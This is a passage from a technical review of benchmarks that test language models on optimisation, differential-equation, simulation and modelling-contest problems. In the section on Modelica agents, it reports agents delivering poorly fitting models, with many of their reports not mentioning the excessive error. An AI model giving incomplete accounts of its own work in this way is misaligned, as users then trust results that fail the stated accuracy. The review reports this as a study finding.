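| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 28 | 22 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

The paper's headline result is 39% for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, but the failures behind it were of different kinds. On 31% of the large instances, the program returned no feasible plan within an hour. On another 9%, its plan was feasible but more than 1% worse than Gurobi's, and on 21% the plan was good but took longer to find than Gurobi's. A program in the last group may have been only a few seconds slower, which a company would not notice.

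The 31% combines wrong constraints, unreadable output, crashes and timeouts. A program that failed the small test also scored zero on all five large instances of that problem. Among the errors the team classified, the largest category was wrong or missing constraints for Claude Opus 4.6 (39.1%) and programming mistakes for Claude Fable 5 (32.0%).

To test whether wrong formulations were the main cause of failure, Kong and colleagues gave five strong models the correct mathematical formulation along with the description for 50 of the problems. On average, the share of feasible plans fell from 49% to 46%, and the share within 1% of Gurobi's result rose from 40% to 41%. This suggests that most failures had other causes.

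Claude Fable 5 improved from 50% to 60% on the second measure, while GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 37% to 29%. With only 50 problems, chance could explain much of either change. Even when given the formulation, Claude Fable 5 missed the quality target on 40% of the instances, so most of its failures on these problems seem to come from designing or programming an algorithm that works at this size.

The published algorithms give a better idea of what experts can achieve. The team reprogrammed all 180, which came within 1% of Gurobi's result on 79% of the large instances and did so at least as fast on 63%. Claude Fable 5's corresponding figures were 60% and 39%. The originals may be better still, because the team had to replace some features it could not reproduce.

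Claude Fable 5 may have seen some of the algorithms in training. Given only the paper's title, it described specific details of the method for 103 of the 180 problems. But the share of its solutions that were good and fast was slightly higher on the other 77, at 42%, so recall does not explain its lead.

The models had only one chance to design each algorithm, apart from fixing crashes. On the 50 hardest problems, agents could instead revise a program up to 20 times, using feedback on its constraint violations, quality and speed. This raised the share of good and fast solutions from 51% to 76–78% on instances the agents had not used for tuning.

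None of these benchmarks measures what a company gains by using a language model's formulation, such as lower costs than under its previous plans. FrontierOR takes its problems from published papers, and OR-License uses real consulting tasks but only compared the agents' plans with the experts' plans.

A competition planned for January and February 2027 will test agents first on some of the FrontierOR problems and then on new ones. In *The FrontierOR Challenge*, Wang, Hajek and colleagues (2026) say they hope to learn whether an agent can replace weeks of expert work on a new problem. Programs in the main track can use only open-source solvers and two processor cores, for at most five minutes per instance, so the results will not be directly comparable with the 39%.

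## Scores on differential-equation word problems

Far fewer researchers have tested language models on differential equations than on optimisation. Most of the problems they use are no harder than the salt tank problem, with one or two changing quantities and every number given in the text. The largest set of results is still the one from 2024 for Mamo's 346 ODE problems.

### Mamo's 346 problems

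Of the 346 problems, 196 need a first-order equation, 110 a second-order equation and 40 a system of equations. Huang and colleagues built them in the same two ways as the optimisation problems, taking some from textbooks and making others by choosing random constants and having GPT-4 write a story around them. Of the stories, 109 are about natural science, and most of the rest are about manufacturing, the environment or business.

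The answer to every Mamo question is a value at one given time, so the benchmark can include a question about how much salt remains after 20 minutes, but not one about when the amount will fall to 5 kg.

The team started with 383 problems. GPT-4 found 10 that a solver could not answer directly, and the team deleted them. A review of the remaining 373 found 29 with missing information, 21 with wrong answers and 18 with unclear wording, so nearly one in five had a fault. The team deleted 27 of the faulty problems and corrected the other 41. Other researchers have audited the optimisation problems, but nobody seems to have audited this corrected set.

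The four students who checked a sample of 50 questions had taken or were taking a course on differential equations. Their answers matched the key on 74%, 84%, 88% and 90% of the questions. The expected response to a faulty question was "error", so the sample seems to have included some problems that are not in the final benchmark. The students' scores are therefore only a rough guide to how a person would do on the benchmark's 346 problems.

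### Scores in 2024

The table shows the share of correct answers before any code repair, with the number of problems in brackets. The column for all 346 problems combines the three columns before it.

| Model | First order (196) | Second order (110) | Systems (40) | All (346) | Programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 71.4 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 99.7 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 36.4 | 40.0 | 54.6 | 96.8 |
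| Llama-3.1-405B | 66.8 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 54.0 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.8 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 51.4 | 93.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.6 | 33.6 | 45.0 | 47.4 | 88.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.3 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 12.7 | 37.3 |

Except for GPT-3.5-turbo, these models rarely failed because their code did not run. o1-preview got 133 problems wrong, but only one of its programs failed to run. GPT-4o got 157 wrong, at most 11 of them because its program did not run, and it solved only two more problems when it could repair its own code.

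Huang and colleagues attribute the lower scores on second-order equations and systems to the larger number of variables and the more complicated relationships between them. Second-order equations also leave more room for error. The program needs a second starting value, and because solve_ivp accepts only first-order equations, it has to treat velocity as a second unknown. A sign error can also change the answer greatly. If a spring pulls a weight back with y″ = −25y and the weight starts at rest 0.1 metres from its resting point, it is 0.028 metres from that point after one second. With the sign reversed, the computed distance is 7.4 metres.

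The paper does not sort the ODE failures by cause, and the only modelling error it describes in detail is in the route-planning file. To show that a changed equation changes the answer, it compares y′ + y = 0 with y′ + 2y = 0. If y starts at 1, the values at t = 1 are 0.368 and 0.135, so answer matching would easily catch that error. Some small models did not follow the instructions at all, including Llama-3-8B, which once replied "I wish you good luck".

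### Correct equations that may have failed

GPT-4o's ODE score rose when Huang and colleagues loosened the tolerance, probably in part because SciPy only approximates the solution. By default, solve_ivp aims for a relative error of about 0.1% at each step, while Mamo allows only 0.01% in the final answer. Suppose a patient has 8,000 units of a drug and loses it at a rate of half the remaining amount per hour. After 10 hours the correct amount is 53.9 units, but solve_ivp with its default settings returns 54.0, which is outside Mamo's tolerance. The equation, the numbers and the choice of solver are all correct, and the program only needs a stricter error setting, such as rtol=1e-8.

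Some of GPT-4o's 157 failures were probably correct formulations, but the exact number is unclear, partly because the paper's figures are inconsistent. In its test of tolerances, GPT-4o scores 50.9% under the official rule and 54.6% with an absolute tolerance twice as wide. The scores in the main results add up to 54.6%, so they may come from the wider tolerance. Even the widest tolerance tested gives only 61.9%, well below the students' scores.

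### No published scores for newer models

No 2025 or 2026 model seems to have a score on Mamo's 346 differential-equation problems. Recent papers that use Mamo keep only the optimisation problems. *Beyond Verified Answers* uses only ComplexLP, and Lin and colleagues describe Mamo as excluding differential equations. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows*, a survey published in August 2026, still cites Mamo as useful evidence on turning a description into a model.

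A current model would probably score far higher than GPT-4o on the ODE problems. The best score on ComplexLP rose from 36% in 2024 to 93% in 2026, although many faulty problems had also been removed from that set by then. Nobody has cleaned the ODE problems in this way, so the highest achievable score on them is unknown.

### ODE-1000

Gaonkar and colleagues published a larger set in September 2025. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from that year, wrote each problem together with its equation, its starting value and a Python program to solve it. The team ran the program and used SymPy, a Python algebra library, to derive an exact formula for the solution. They kept a problem only if the program's output was within 1% of the formula over the whole time interval. This left 1,000 problems, 900 for training and 100 for testing.

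The table shows four small models' results on the test problems before and after training. The paper's accuracy figure is based only on the programs that ran, so the last column gives the number of correct solutions out of all 100.

| Model | Programs that ran | Correct, of those that ran (%) | Correct, of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 21 | 48 | 10 |
| Llama2-7B, trained | 100 | 87 | 87 |
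| Qwen3-0.6B | 27 | 63 | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained | 97 | 88 | 85 |
| Qwen2-7B | 93 | 91 | 85 |
| Qwen2-7B, trained | 99 | 95 | 94 |
| Llama3-8B | 96 | 90 | 86 |
| Llama3-8B, trained | 98 | 95 | 93 |

For the two weakest models, most of the gain came from learning to write code that runs. Gaonkar and colleagues also report that Qwen3-8B, a newer model, scored nearly 100% without training, with only a worked example in the prompt, but they give no exact score.

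These problems are much easier than Mamo's. Llama3-8B solved 86 of the 100 without training, but its close successor Llama-3.1-8B solved only 20% of Mamo's ODE problems, or 23% after GPT-4 had repaired its code. The 1% tolerance explains part of the difference. For example, it would accept a salt-tank model that assumes constant volume if the problem covered only the first 20 minutes. The wording of the problems explains more of it. The team prompted GPT-4.1 for problems that are very hard to turn into equations, but the sample problem in the same prompt gives the equation in words, with a population that grows "at a rate proportional to its current size" and a constant of 0.3. The worked example given to the tested models even includes the equation itself.

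The filter removes every equation that SymPy cannot solve exactly, which excludes most of the equations people need a numerical solver for. It also checks GPT-4.1's program against GPT-4.1's equation, but checks neither against the description. If GPT-4.1 used the same wrong equation in both places, the problem would pass the filter, and a model that wrote the correct equation would be marked wrong. The training and test problems also come from the same generator, so a trained model has seen hundreds of problems in the same style as the test.

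### Recognising a stiff equation

Gaonkar and colleagues also tested whether models choose the right kind of solver once they have the equation. They wrote equations that look stiff but are not, such as

y′ = (20000(sin²t + cos²t) − 20000)y + cos t.

Since sin²t + cos²t is always 1, the bracket is zero and the equation reduces to y′ = cos t, which any explicit method can handle. The team used three groups of equations, in which the large numbers cancel through trigonometry, inverse functions or ordinary algebra. Each model had to answer "explicit solver" or "implicit solver".

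With the basic prompt, GPT-4.1 chose correctly for 21.7% of the trigonometric equations, 76.4% of those with inverse functions and 92.6% of the algebraic ones. With a longer prompt, it got all of them right. When it was wrong, it usually cited only the large coefficient. In one algebraic case, it evaluated the coefficient at t = 0 but got 625 instead of 0.

The longer prompt included an instruction to simplify the equation first, and the team attributes the gain to this instruction. But the prompt also included a rule of thumb for how negative a coefficient has to be before an equation counts as stiff, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Qwen3-8B scored 100% on all three groups with either prompt when it could reason before answering.

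The correct answer to every question in the test is "explicit solver", so a model that always gave that answer would score 100%. The test therefore cannot show whether GPT-4.1 recognises a stiff equation. The mistake it does measure, choosing an implicit solver when an explicit one would do, is the less harmful one, because an implicit method still solves y′ = cos t correctly and only does extra work.

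*Training Numerical Intelligence via Auto-Diagnosis and Skill Discovery* (October 2026) presents a more demanding test of the solving step. Models receive equations from systems biology, which are often stiff and have up to 77 changing quantities, and must write the solver themselves using only basic Python and NumPy. The test does not measure formulation, because the equations are given.

Models can also write out a numerical solution themselves instead of using a solver, but their errors are then hard to see. *When LLMs Solve ODEs* tested six leading models this way and found solutions that looked plausible but broke conservation laws by orders of magnitude. It proposes checking whether each step of a solution follows from the equation. This check finds arithmetic errors, but it would not detect that the model had solved the wrong equation.

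### Ten problems in September 2026

The most recent test of formulation is much smaller. In *Can LLMs Solve Ordinary Differential Equations?* (September 2026), Samanjata, Santin and colleagues gave five models ten first-order problems from university courses. Each model had to describe the equation in words and symbols, then write a program using solve_ivp or odeint that printed the answer. The prompt contained three solved examples, on exponential growth, cooling and an electric circuit.

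| Model | Equation (%) | Final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96 | 40 |

Samanjata and colleagues conclude that the models formulate well but have trouble turning the equation into code. The results for each problem suggest a more specific pattern. The next table groups the ten problems by what each one requires.

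| What the question requires | Problems | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Value at a given time, all constants given | Salt tank, falling body, inflation, compound interest | 20 of 20 |
| Time to reach a value, all constants given | Charging a capacitor | 4 of 5 |
| Starting value, all constants given | Current in a coil | 2 of 5 |
| Value at a given time, constant not given | Radioactive decay | 2 of 5 |
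| Time to reach a value, constant not given | Shrinking village, growing bacteria | 0 of 10 |
| Starting value, constant not given | Cooling body | 0 of 5 |

The models answered every question of the kind Mamo asks. Their record on questions with a missing constant was 2 out of 20.

### Finding the constant first

In the village problem, 10,000 people live in a village in Angola, and the population falls at a rate proportional to its size. After 3 years it is 8,000. When will it be 5,000?

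The equation is P′ = −kP, with P(0) = 10,000. A solver cannot start from this because the problem does not give a value for k. The modeller has to get k from the other fact in the text, that P(3) = 8,000. Since P(t) = 10,000e^(−kt), k = ln(1.25)/3, or about 0.0744 per year. The population then halves after ln 2/k, or about 9.3 years.

A program faces one more difficulty. Given a starting value, solve_ivp computes the population at later times, but the question gives the population and asks for the time. The program can handle this with an "event", a function that becomes zero at the moment of interest:

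```
from math import log
from scipy.integrate import solve_ivp

k = log(10000 / 8000) / 3

def rate(t, P):
    return -k * P

def reached(t, P):
    return P[0] - 5000

result = solve_ivp(rate, [0, 50], [10000], events=reached, rtol=1e-8)
print(round(result.t_events[0][0], 2))
```

This program prints 9.32. It can still go wrong in several ways when the equation is correct. If it treats the 20% loss over 3 years as a rate of 6.67% a year, it prints 10.4. If it solves the equation over only the first 5 years, the event never occurs and the last line crashes.

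An inverse question works back from a known result to an unknown time, constant or starting value. The cooling problem has two unknowns, the rate constant and the body's starting temperature. The body enters a 30°F room and is at 0°F after 10 minutes and 15°F after 20. Its difference from the room's temperature halves in the 10 minutes between measurements, from 30 degrees to 15, so the difference was 60 degrees at the start and the body was at −30°F. A program has to find the rate constant from the two measurements and then work back in time from one of them.

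In both problems a formula gives the constant. Most equations used in practice have no such formula, so the program has to guess a constant, solve the equation, compare the result with the measurement and adjust the guess, perhaps dozens of times.

### Are inverse questions really that hard?

A missing constant adds a step, but it's unlikely that all five models lacked the mathematics for it. GPT-5, an older model than GPT-5.2, solved 27 of 30 competition problems without a solver in the test by Cao and colleagues, and a problem about a population halving needs only a logarithm. It is also odd that Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, came first and GPT-5.2 came last.

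The marking may explain some of the failures. In the bacteria problem, a population of 60 cells divides every 20 minutes, and the task is to find how long it takes to reach 20,000. The answer is 168 minutes or 2.79 hours, but the question does not specify a unit, so a correct program would fail if it printed the answer in one unit and the reference answer was in the other. The paper does not reproduce the failed programs, so it is unclear how many had errors that would matter to a user.

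Some passes are also doubtful. An answer passes if it is within 5% of the reference, and apparently also if it is within 0.1 of it. The correct charging time for the capacitor is 0.055 seconds, so a program that printed zero would pass under the second rule. The compound-interest problem specifies continuous compounding, which turns $10,000 at 7.5% into $18,221 in eight years. Annual compounding is a different model, but its answer of $17,835 is only 2.1% lower, so it also passes.

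Ten problems are too few to rank the five models reliably. A model that would solve 55% of such problems in the long run could easily score from 40% to 70% on ten.

### The apparent conflict with Mamo

Samanjata and colleagues found that models wrote almost perfect equations but weak programs. Mamo's results seem to show the opposite, since nearly all of the strong models' programs ran but many returned wrong answers. Most of this disagreement comes from how the two studies attribute errors.

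Mamo counts a program that runs but prints a wrong number as a modelling failure. In the 2026 study, the code score is zero whenever the final answer is wrong and matches the final-answer score in every case, so it adds no information about the code. The equation automatically gets full marks if the final answer is right. Otherwise, GPT-5.3-Codex and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 compare the model's description with the reference, and the equation's score is the average of their two similarity scores.

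These similarity scores were generous, with no equation scoring below 0.75 even when the program failed. For the village problem, scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.95 although all five answers were wrong. The 96% to 98% is therefore an average of partial credit, not the share of equations that were correct.

Whether the village failures are coding errors is also debatable. The condition P(3) = 8,000 is part of the formulation, because the problem has no definite answer without it. If a model wrote P′ = −kP and never used the 8,000, it left out a condition, which is a structural error. A judge comparing two texts could still rate them 95% similar, since the main equation is the same.

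The problems differ too. Mamo includes second-order equations and systems, on which the 2024 models did worst, while all ten problems in the 2026 study are first-order. Unlike the 2026 study, Mamo has no questions that ask for a time. The results are closer for final answers to first-order problems alone. The best 2024 models got about 70% of Mamo's right, and the newer models got all 20 answers right on the four most similar problems in the 2026 study. The remaining gap could reflect real progress, or the 5% tolerance and the familiarity of these four textbook exercises.

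### Inverse questions outside the classroom

*Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?* (Kodathala and Vunnam, 2026) is a larger study of questions that work backwards from a result, but it uses engineering formulas instead of differential equations. Its 100 word problems have unknowns that algebra cannot isolate. For example, finding a satellite's position requires solving E − 0.6 sin E = 0.6 for the angle E, which is about 1.147. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, first gave the number directly. They then wrote only the equation and a starting guess, and a standard root-finding program solved it.

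The average error was between 77% and 126% for the direct answers and between 23% and 30% with the root-finder. The direct condition was harsh because the prompt asked only for the number. Even so, an average error of 23% is large when a program does the calculation. The root-finder is accurate, so the remaining errors must come mostly from wrong equations, poor starting guesses or ambiguous problems. One published example describes a pipe as smooth and then gives its roughness. The friction factor is 0.0180 if the modeller treats the pipe as smooth and 0.0195 if they use the stated roughness.

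In scientific work, the constants in a differential equation are usually estimated from many noisy measurements, and no choice of constants fits them all exactly. *Using Local Large Language Models to Build Reproducible and Differentiable ODE Parameter Estimation Pipelines* (2025) tested three locally run models on writing programs that fit constants to data. Several of the tasks came from biology, and one involved a stiff, oscillating chemical reaction in which only some quantities were measured. Newer and larger models completed more of the tasks, although some were slower.

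The paper warns that a completed run does not prove the equation right. A good fit to the data does not prove it either. In the village problem, P′ = −kP fits the figures of 10,000 people at the start and 8,000 after 3 years, but so does an equation in which the village loses 667 people every year, whatever its size. The first equation predicts that the population will reach 5,000 after 9.3 years, and the second predicts 7.5 years.

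## Larger dynamical models and open-ended modelling

A salt-mixing tank can be modelled with one differential equation, but a car on four sprung wheels needs dozens, and engineers rarely write them out by hand. They specify the car's parts, the mass and stiffness of each, and how they are connected, and a simulation program assembles and solves the equations. To model the car from a description, a language model has to choose the right parts, connect them correctly and give each one the right parameter values.

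### Machines described in text

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, August 2026) presents 84 such tasks, from a single pendulum to a wind turbine with a flexible tower. The task descriptions are very complete. The one for Newton's cradle gives the mass and radius of the four spheres, the length of their suspensions and every starting position. The language model first picks the building blocks it needs from a list, then receives short instructions for using them and writes a program for Exudyn, a Python package that simulates connected bodies.

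To count as correct, the language model's program must have the same parts as an expert's program for the same numbers, joined in the same way and with the same properties, and must produce almost exactly the same motion. This catches errors that happen not to affect the motion, which comparing only the answers would miss. But it can also reject a correct model. For example, a spring and a damper can be modelled as one combined part or two separate ones with the same motion, but only one version matches the expert's program.

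The team tested 32 open-weight models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2 on 1,000 problems with rigid bodies. Eight of these models were also tested on 240 machines with flexible parts. The table shows the success rates for five of the models.

| Model | Ran to the end | Right connections | Right motion | Everything right | Flexible machines, everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 96.1 | 91.4 | 65.4 |
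| GPT-5.2 | 98.9 | 98.2 | 91.5 | 86.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 94.0 | 91.0 | 83.3 | 82.1 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.9 | 94.3 | 84.3 | 81.1 | 52.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.8 | 85.3 | 72.0 | 67.6 | 15.4 |

On the rigid-body problems, the strongest models almost always connected the parts correctly and failed mainly by giving the parts the wrong properties. Many of these failures were more than copying errors. A wrong moment of inertia, for example, usually came from treating a body as the wrong shape. Wrong starting velocities mostly occurred with rolling wheels, whose spin has to match their forward speed.

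Flexible machines are harder mainly because the language model has to construct the exact shape of each part. Opus 4.8 got 82.7% of the parts right, and a machine reached assembly only if all its parts were correct. It completed 92% of the machines that reached assembly, about the same as its rigid-body score. It never correctly built a bearing block that needs a bevel on particular edges.

In one assembly task, models had to stand a table on the ground, with the origin of the table's coordinates at the centre of the tabletop. The table has to rise by the length of the legs plus half the thickness of the top, but many models raised it by only the length of the legs. If the top is 4 cm thick, this puts the feet 2 cm below the ground, though the simulation still runs.

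Gerstmayr and colleagues acknowledge that, on the rigid-body problems, the best proprietary model exposed about as many mistakes in their task descriptions and reference programs as it made itself. They found these mistakes by examining the tasks that the best models failed. This check would miss any mistake that the models shared with the reference, so the top scores may be slightly too high.

### Water networks and industrial plants

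Modelica is an open language for describing physical systems as components, such as pumps, motors and springs, joined at connectors. A compiler combines the equations of all the components and connections into one system for a solver.

*Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (Stürmer, Knack and colleagues, July 2026) tested ten language models, including Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on simulations of pipes, pumps and tanks. The input was a structured file listing every component, its connections and its values with units, so the models had no prose to interpret. They had to write functions that turn any such file into a simulation, either in Modelica or with WNTR, a Python library for water networks. This meant choosing the right library component for each pump or valve and converting the units.

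The main measure, simulation fidelity, is the share of a network's components whose pressure or flow over time differs from the reference by an average of at most 5% of the reference's range. The team also gave two of the models to a coding agent, which could see the library's source code. In one version, the agent had to revise its code until a validation program accepted it, but this program checked only that the code ran.

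| Model and method | Modelica functions that ran (%) | Modelica fidelity | WNTR functions that ran (%) | WNTR fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5, single answer | 87 | 0 | 83 | 0.13 |
| Kimi-K2.5, agent | 69 | 0 | 89 | 0.13 |
| Kimi-K2.5, agent with validation | 92 | 0 | 94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, single answer | 46 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, agent | 26 | 0 | 89 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, agent with validation | 85 | 0 | 94 | 0.06 |

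Validation nearly doubled the share of Qwen3-Coder-Next's Modelica functions that ran, compared with a single answer. The percentages are consistent with 13 functions written three times each, so Kimi-K2.5's gain from 87% to 92% would be two functions out of 39. Kimi-K2.5's WNTR fidelity also rose, to 0.38, but this gain is uncertain too because the reported spread is as large as the average.

None of the Modelica simulations got any component right, even when the code compiled and ran. Stürmer and colleagues attribute this to wrong choices of component and wrong units. Checking that the code runs cannot detect either error.

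Some components may be correct even when fidelity is zero, because one badly chosen pump in a connected network changes the pressures and flows elsewhere. The measure also penalises small errors heavily in quantities that barely change. If a pressure stays between 2.00 and 2.02 bar, an average error of 0.01 bar is half of its range and fails, although it is only 0.5% of the pressure. The input was ambiguous too, since it labelled parts only as "valve" or "pump" and the Modelica library has several kinds of each.

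### Agents that can compare their model with measurements

Current language models can work in Modelica itself. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (October 2026), Frochte and Schmidt gave agents a short description of a device, recordings of its behaviour and a Modelica simulator. The agents had to build a model from library components, estimate its constants from the recordings and write a report. They worked on four simulated systems (a weight on a spring, a sled on a spring, a motor with a flywheel and a battery-powered drive train) and one real device, a switching magnet. Some descriptions left out a mechanism, such as the sled's friction, which the agent had to notice in the recordings.

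A model of a simulated system counted as correct if it used only permitted library components to represent the physics and its error was at most √2 times the measurement noise in every experiment the agent received. If the noise has size σ and the model has an additional error b, the typical difference from the measurements is √(σ² + b²). This equals √2σ when b equals σ, so a model meets the error limit if its own error is no larger than the noise.

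Of the 16 models tested, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol solved all four simulated systems in every run, with three to five runs per system. Seven others, all open-weight, never matched the measurements closely enough to solve any system. The remaining models solved some systems or succeeded in only some runs.

Seven language models never succeeded. The others failed 58 of 138 runs. In 39 of these failures, the agent delivered a model whose error was too large even on the recordings used to fit it. The task stated the noise level, so the agent could have checked this with one division. In 23 of the 39, the agent's report mentioned excessive error or a limitation of the model.

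Some of these agents had the right equations but gave them the wrong input. The recordings list the force on the weight or the sled at regular intervals, and many agents joined the points with straight lines, which turns a sudden push into a gradual one. With that input, even the true mass and stiffness gave errors more than twice the noise. Agents joined the points this way in 17 of the 22 poor fits on these two systems, and in none of the 38 successful runs.

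In a follow-up on cases where two models had usually failed, Frochte and Schmidt stated the required accuracy in the task text. The models then succeeded in 13 of 24 runs, compared with none of nine with the original text. But agents that detected a poor fit still had to find the cause, and several reported the shortfall without fixing it.

A model can also match every measurement and be physically impossible. For the drive train, an agent using the smallest model, Qwen3.8, delivered a motor that took in 31.4 kJ of electrical energy and put out 59.2 kJ of mechanical energy. The current i in the motor follows

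L i′ = U − R i − kₑ ω,

where U is the battery voltage, R the resistance, L the inductance and ω the speed. The constant kₑ gives the voltage that the turning motor produces, and another constant, kₜ, gives the torque per unit of current. In this type of motor the two constants must be equal, but the agent fitted them separately and got 0.614 and 1.158.

The measurements could not expose the error because multiplying U, R, L and kₑ by the same factor changes neither the current nor the torque kₜi. Comparing energy in with energy out reveals the error immediately. The model also broke the rule on library components, but Frochte and Schmidt show that a version with a permitted battery would have satisfied that rule and passed the accuracy test.

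Because the speed barely changed during the drive-train experiments, the data fit both friction that grows with speed and friction that stays constant, just as two equations fit the data for the shrinking village. To test how well the delivered models would adapt, Frochte and Schmidt increased one property of a device by half and made the same change in the models. All 39 successful models of the spring and the motor remained accurate, but only 6 of the 19 successful sled models did, because the recordings had not fully determined the sled's friction.

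The fluid study's agents had no measurements to compare their results with, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol are also newer than the models in the fluid study, and Frochte and Schmidt did not test any fluid systems.

### Descriptions of partial differential equations

A partial differential equation (PDE) involves rates of change in more than one variable, usually time and position. The temperature u of a thin plate, for example, follows

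∂u/∂t = α(∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²),

where α depends on the material. As *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* sets out, the problem is complete only with an initial condition and boundary conditions. For the plate, these are the starting temperatures and what happens at the edges.

*Lang-PINN* (He, You and colleagues, 2025) introduces Task2PDE, a dataset for testing how well language models find the equation from a description. It covers eight families of PDEs, with 50 descriptions of each family at each of four levels of wording, or 1,600 in all. The first level describes only the physics. The second adds irrelevant remarks, such as one about a loud coffee machine in the laboratory. The third also repeats the physics in other words, and the fourth breaks everything into fragments in a confusing order.

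The four models tested (Llama 2, Vicuna, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen) became less accurate as the wording became harder. The paper shows the results only in graphs. Its main score compares the symbols in the generated equation with those in the reference. He and colleagues call this score "overly strict" because it can treat u_xx and ∂²u/∂x², two notations for the same derivative, as different.

Strict matching can lower scores, but it does not easily explain why they fall as the wording gets harder. The reference equation is the same at all four levels, so a penalty for notation should lower scores about equally at each, unless harder wording also changes the notation that models choose. He and colleagues also used a looser score that compares the equations' meaning, and they describe a sharp decline for all the unaided models in a comparison that included both scores. The harder wording therefore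 probably caused real errors, although it is hard to tell how many without published numbers.

Other features of the dataset make the scores hard to interpret. In the published example, the plainest description says both that all four edges of a plate are exposed to the air and that two of them are perfectly insulated. It gives no value for α or for any temperature, so a model could not recover a reference equation that contained numbers. Both score definitions also omit the boundary conditions, even though these distinguish one heated plate from another.

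This does not necessarily conflict with OPT-Engine's finding that wording matters little, because that finding came from technical texts, not cluttered ones. Llama 2 and Vicuna also date from 2023, and a current model might easily ignore the coffee machine.

### Contest problems with no prescribed model

All these tests fix the type of model in advance, but in a modelling contest, choosing it is part of the task. A good model for deciding where a city should station its ambulances could be an integer program, a simulation of emergency calls or a formula from queuing theory.

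*MM-Agent* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MM-Bench, a benchmark of 111 such problems from two international student contests, the MCM and ICM, held between 2000 and 2025. The problems cover ten fields, including physics, biology and economics. The paper also presents an agent that analyses the problem, formulates a model, solves it and writes a report. Using GPT-4o, the agent scored 11.88% higher than human experts' solutions, at a cost of $0.88 per problem.

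The problems have no reference answers, so solutions are graded. *Sci-Mind* (2026), which uses the same procedure, describes it as marks from 1 to 10 for problem analysis, the model's rigour, its practicality and the analysis of results. Each problem is graded three times and the marks are averaged. The human "experts" in that paper are contest entrants whose reports won an Honorable Mention or better.

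Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We?*, tested how well an automatic grader using this kind of general marking scheme agrees with people. Language models wrote reports on problems from a Chinese postgraduate contest, and students who had won medals in modelling contests marked the reports. Agreement between the automatic and human grades was 0.012, on a scale where 1 means full agreement and values near 0 mean none. Most of the automatic grades lay between 6.5 and 8.5, even for reports with clear faults.

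The same team wrote expert-checked criteria for each part of each problem, and automatic grades based on these reached an agreement score of 0.673. That comparison favours the new method, because the students marked with the same criteria. The measure also requires the marks to match, so a grader that ranked the reports correctly but gave each one three extra points would score poorly. Even so, 0.012 is too low to support fine comparisons. If the human reports in MM-Bench averaged about 7, the agent's lead of 11.88% would be roughly 0.8 points, a small difference to rely on with such a grader.

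On the problem-specific criteria, the language models came close to experts in understanding the problem. They scored about 4 to 6 out of 10 for making assumptions and for building and solving the model, and 2 to 3 for writing code and checking the results. The language models tested included DeepSeek-V3.2, o4-mini and Qwen models with up to 235 billion parameters, so these scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

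Two undergraduate teams that used MM-Agent in the 2025 contest won Finalist awards, placing them in the top 2% of 27,456 teams. This is stronger evidence than the automatic grades because official contest judges assessed the work, but it does not show how much of that work the students did themselves.

Other researchers have tried to make grading less subjective. *ModelingAgent* (2025) bases its criteria on the official judges' published comments. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) replaces grades with fully automatic checks on contest problems, including whether a solution is feasible and whether certain statements can be proved in Lean. A program can check that an ambulance plan stays within its budget, but judging whether the plan should have allowed for rush-hour traffic is much harder to automate.

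## Trials of remedies and what they reveal about the failures

Attempts to improve language models' formulations also provide evidence about why the models fail. If a short reminder corrects an error, the model could already write the correct formulation but needed prompting. If an error disappears when the model answers eight times and its most common answer is used, the error was probably random, since a misreading of the problem would usually recur.

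GPT-OSS-20B made many such slips on ComplexLP. On the cleaned sets that Zhang and colleagues prepared for their training method OptiMind, it solved 65.0% of ComplexLP with one answer and 89.7% by taking the most common of eight answers. On IndustryOR, the same method raised its score only from 66.2% to 75.9%, so more of its errors there were consistent across answers.

### Training on generated problems

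Worked examples of optimisation formulations are scarce, so several teams generate their own. ORLM uses a partly automatic process to produce word problems with formulations and code, then trains an open model with 8 billion parameters on these examples. For OptMATH's training set, a generator for one of 53 problem classes produces a mathematical instance, and a language model describes it in words. A model then turns the words back into a formulation, and the example stays in the set only if the solver's results for the original instance and the new formulation agree.

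A model trained to imitate examples also learns their mistakes. The OptiMind team found that 180 of the 2,700 problems in OR-Instruct, ORLM's training set, lacked data. When a larger model answered each problem 64 times, its most common answer differed from the original in 602 cases. Some of the new answers may be wrong too, but training on the cleaned examples raised GPT-OSS-20B's average score across the three test sets from 68.2% to 81.7%, whereas training on the original examples lowered it to 57.9%.

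The cleaned examples follow the same conventions as the team's test sets, which could inflate the gain. But the trained model also improved on versions that other teams had cleaned. Its score rose from 60.4% to 79.8% on SIRL's version of ComplexLP and from 68.1% to 85.2% on the survey's version. On the other teams' versions of IndustryOR, it gained only 3 to 5 points.

### Rewarding the right answer

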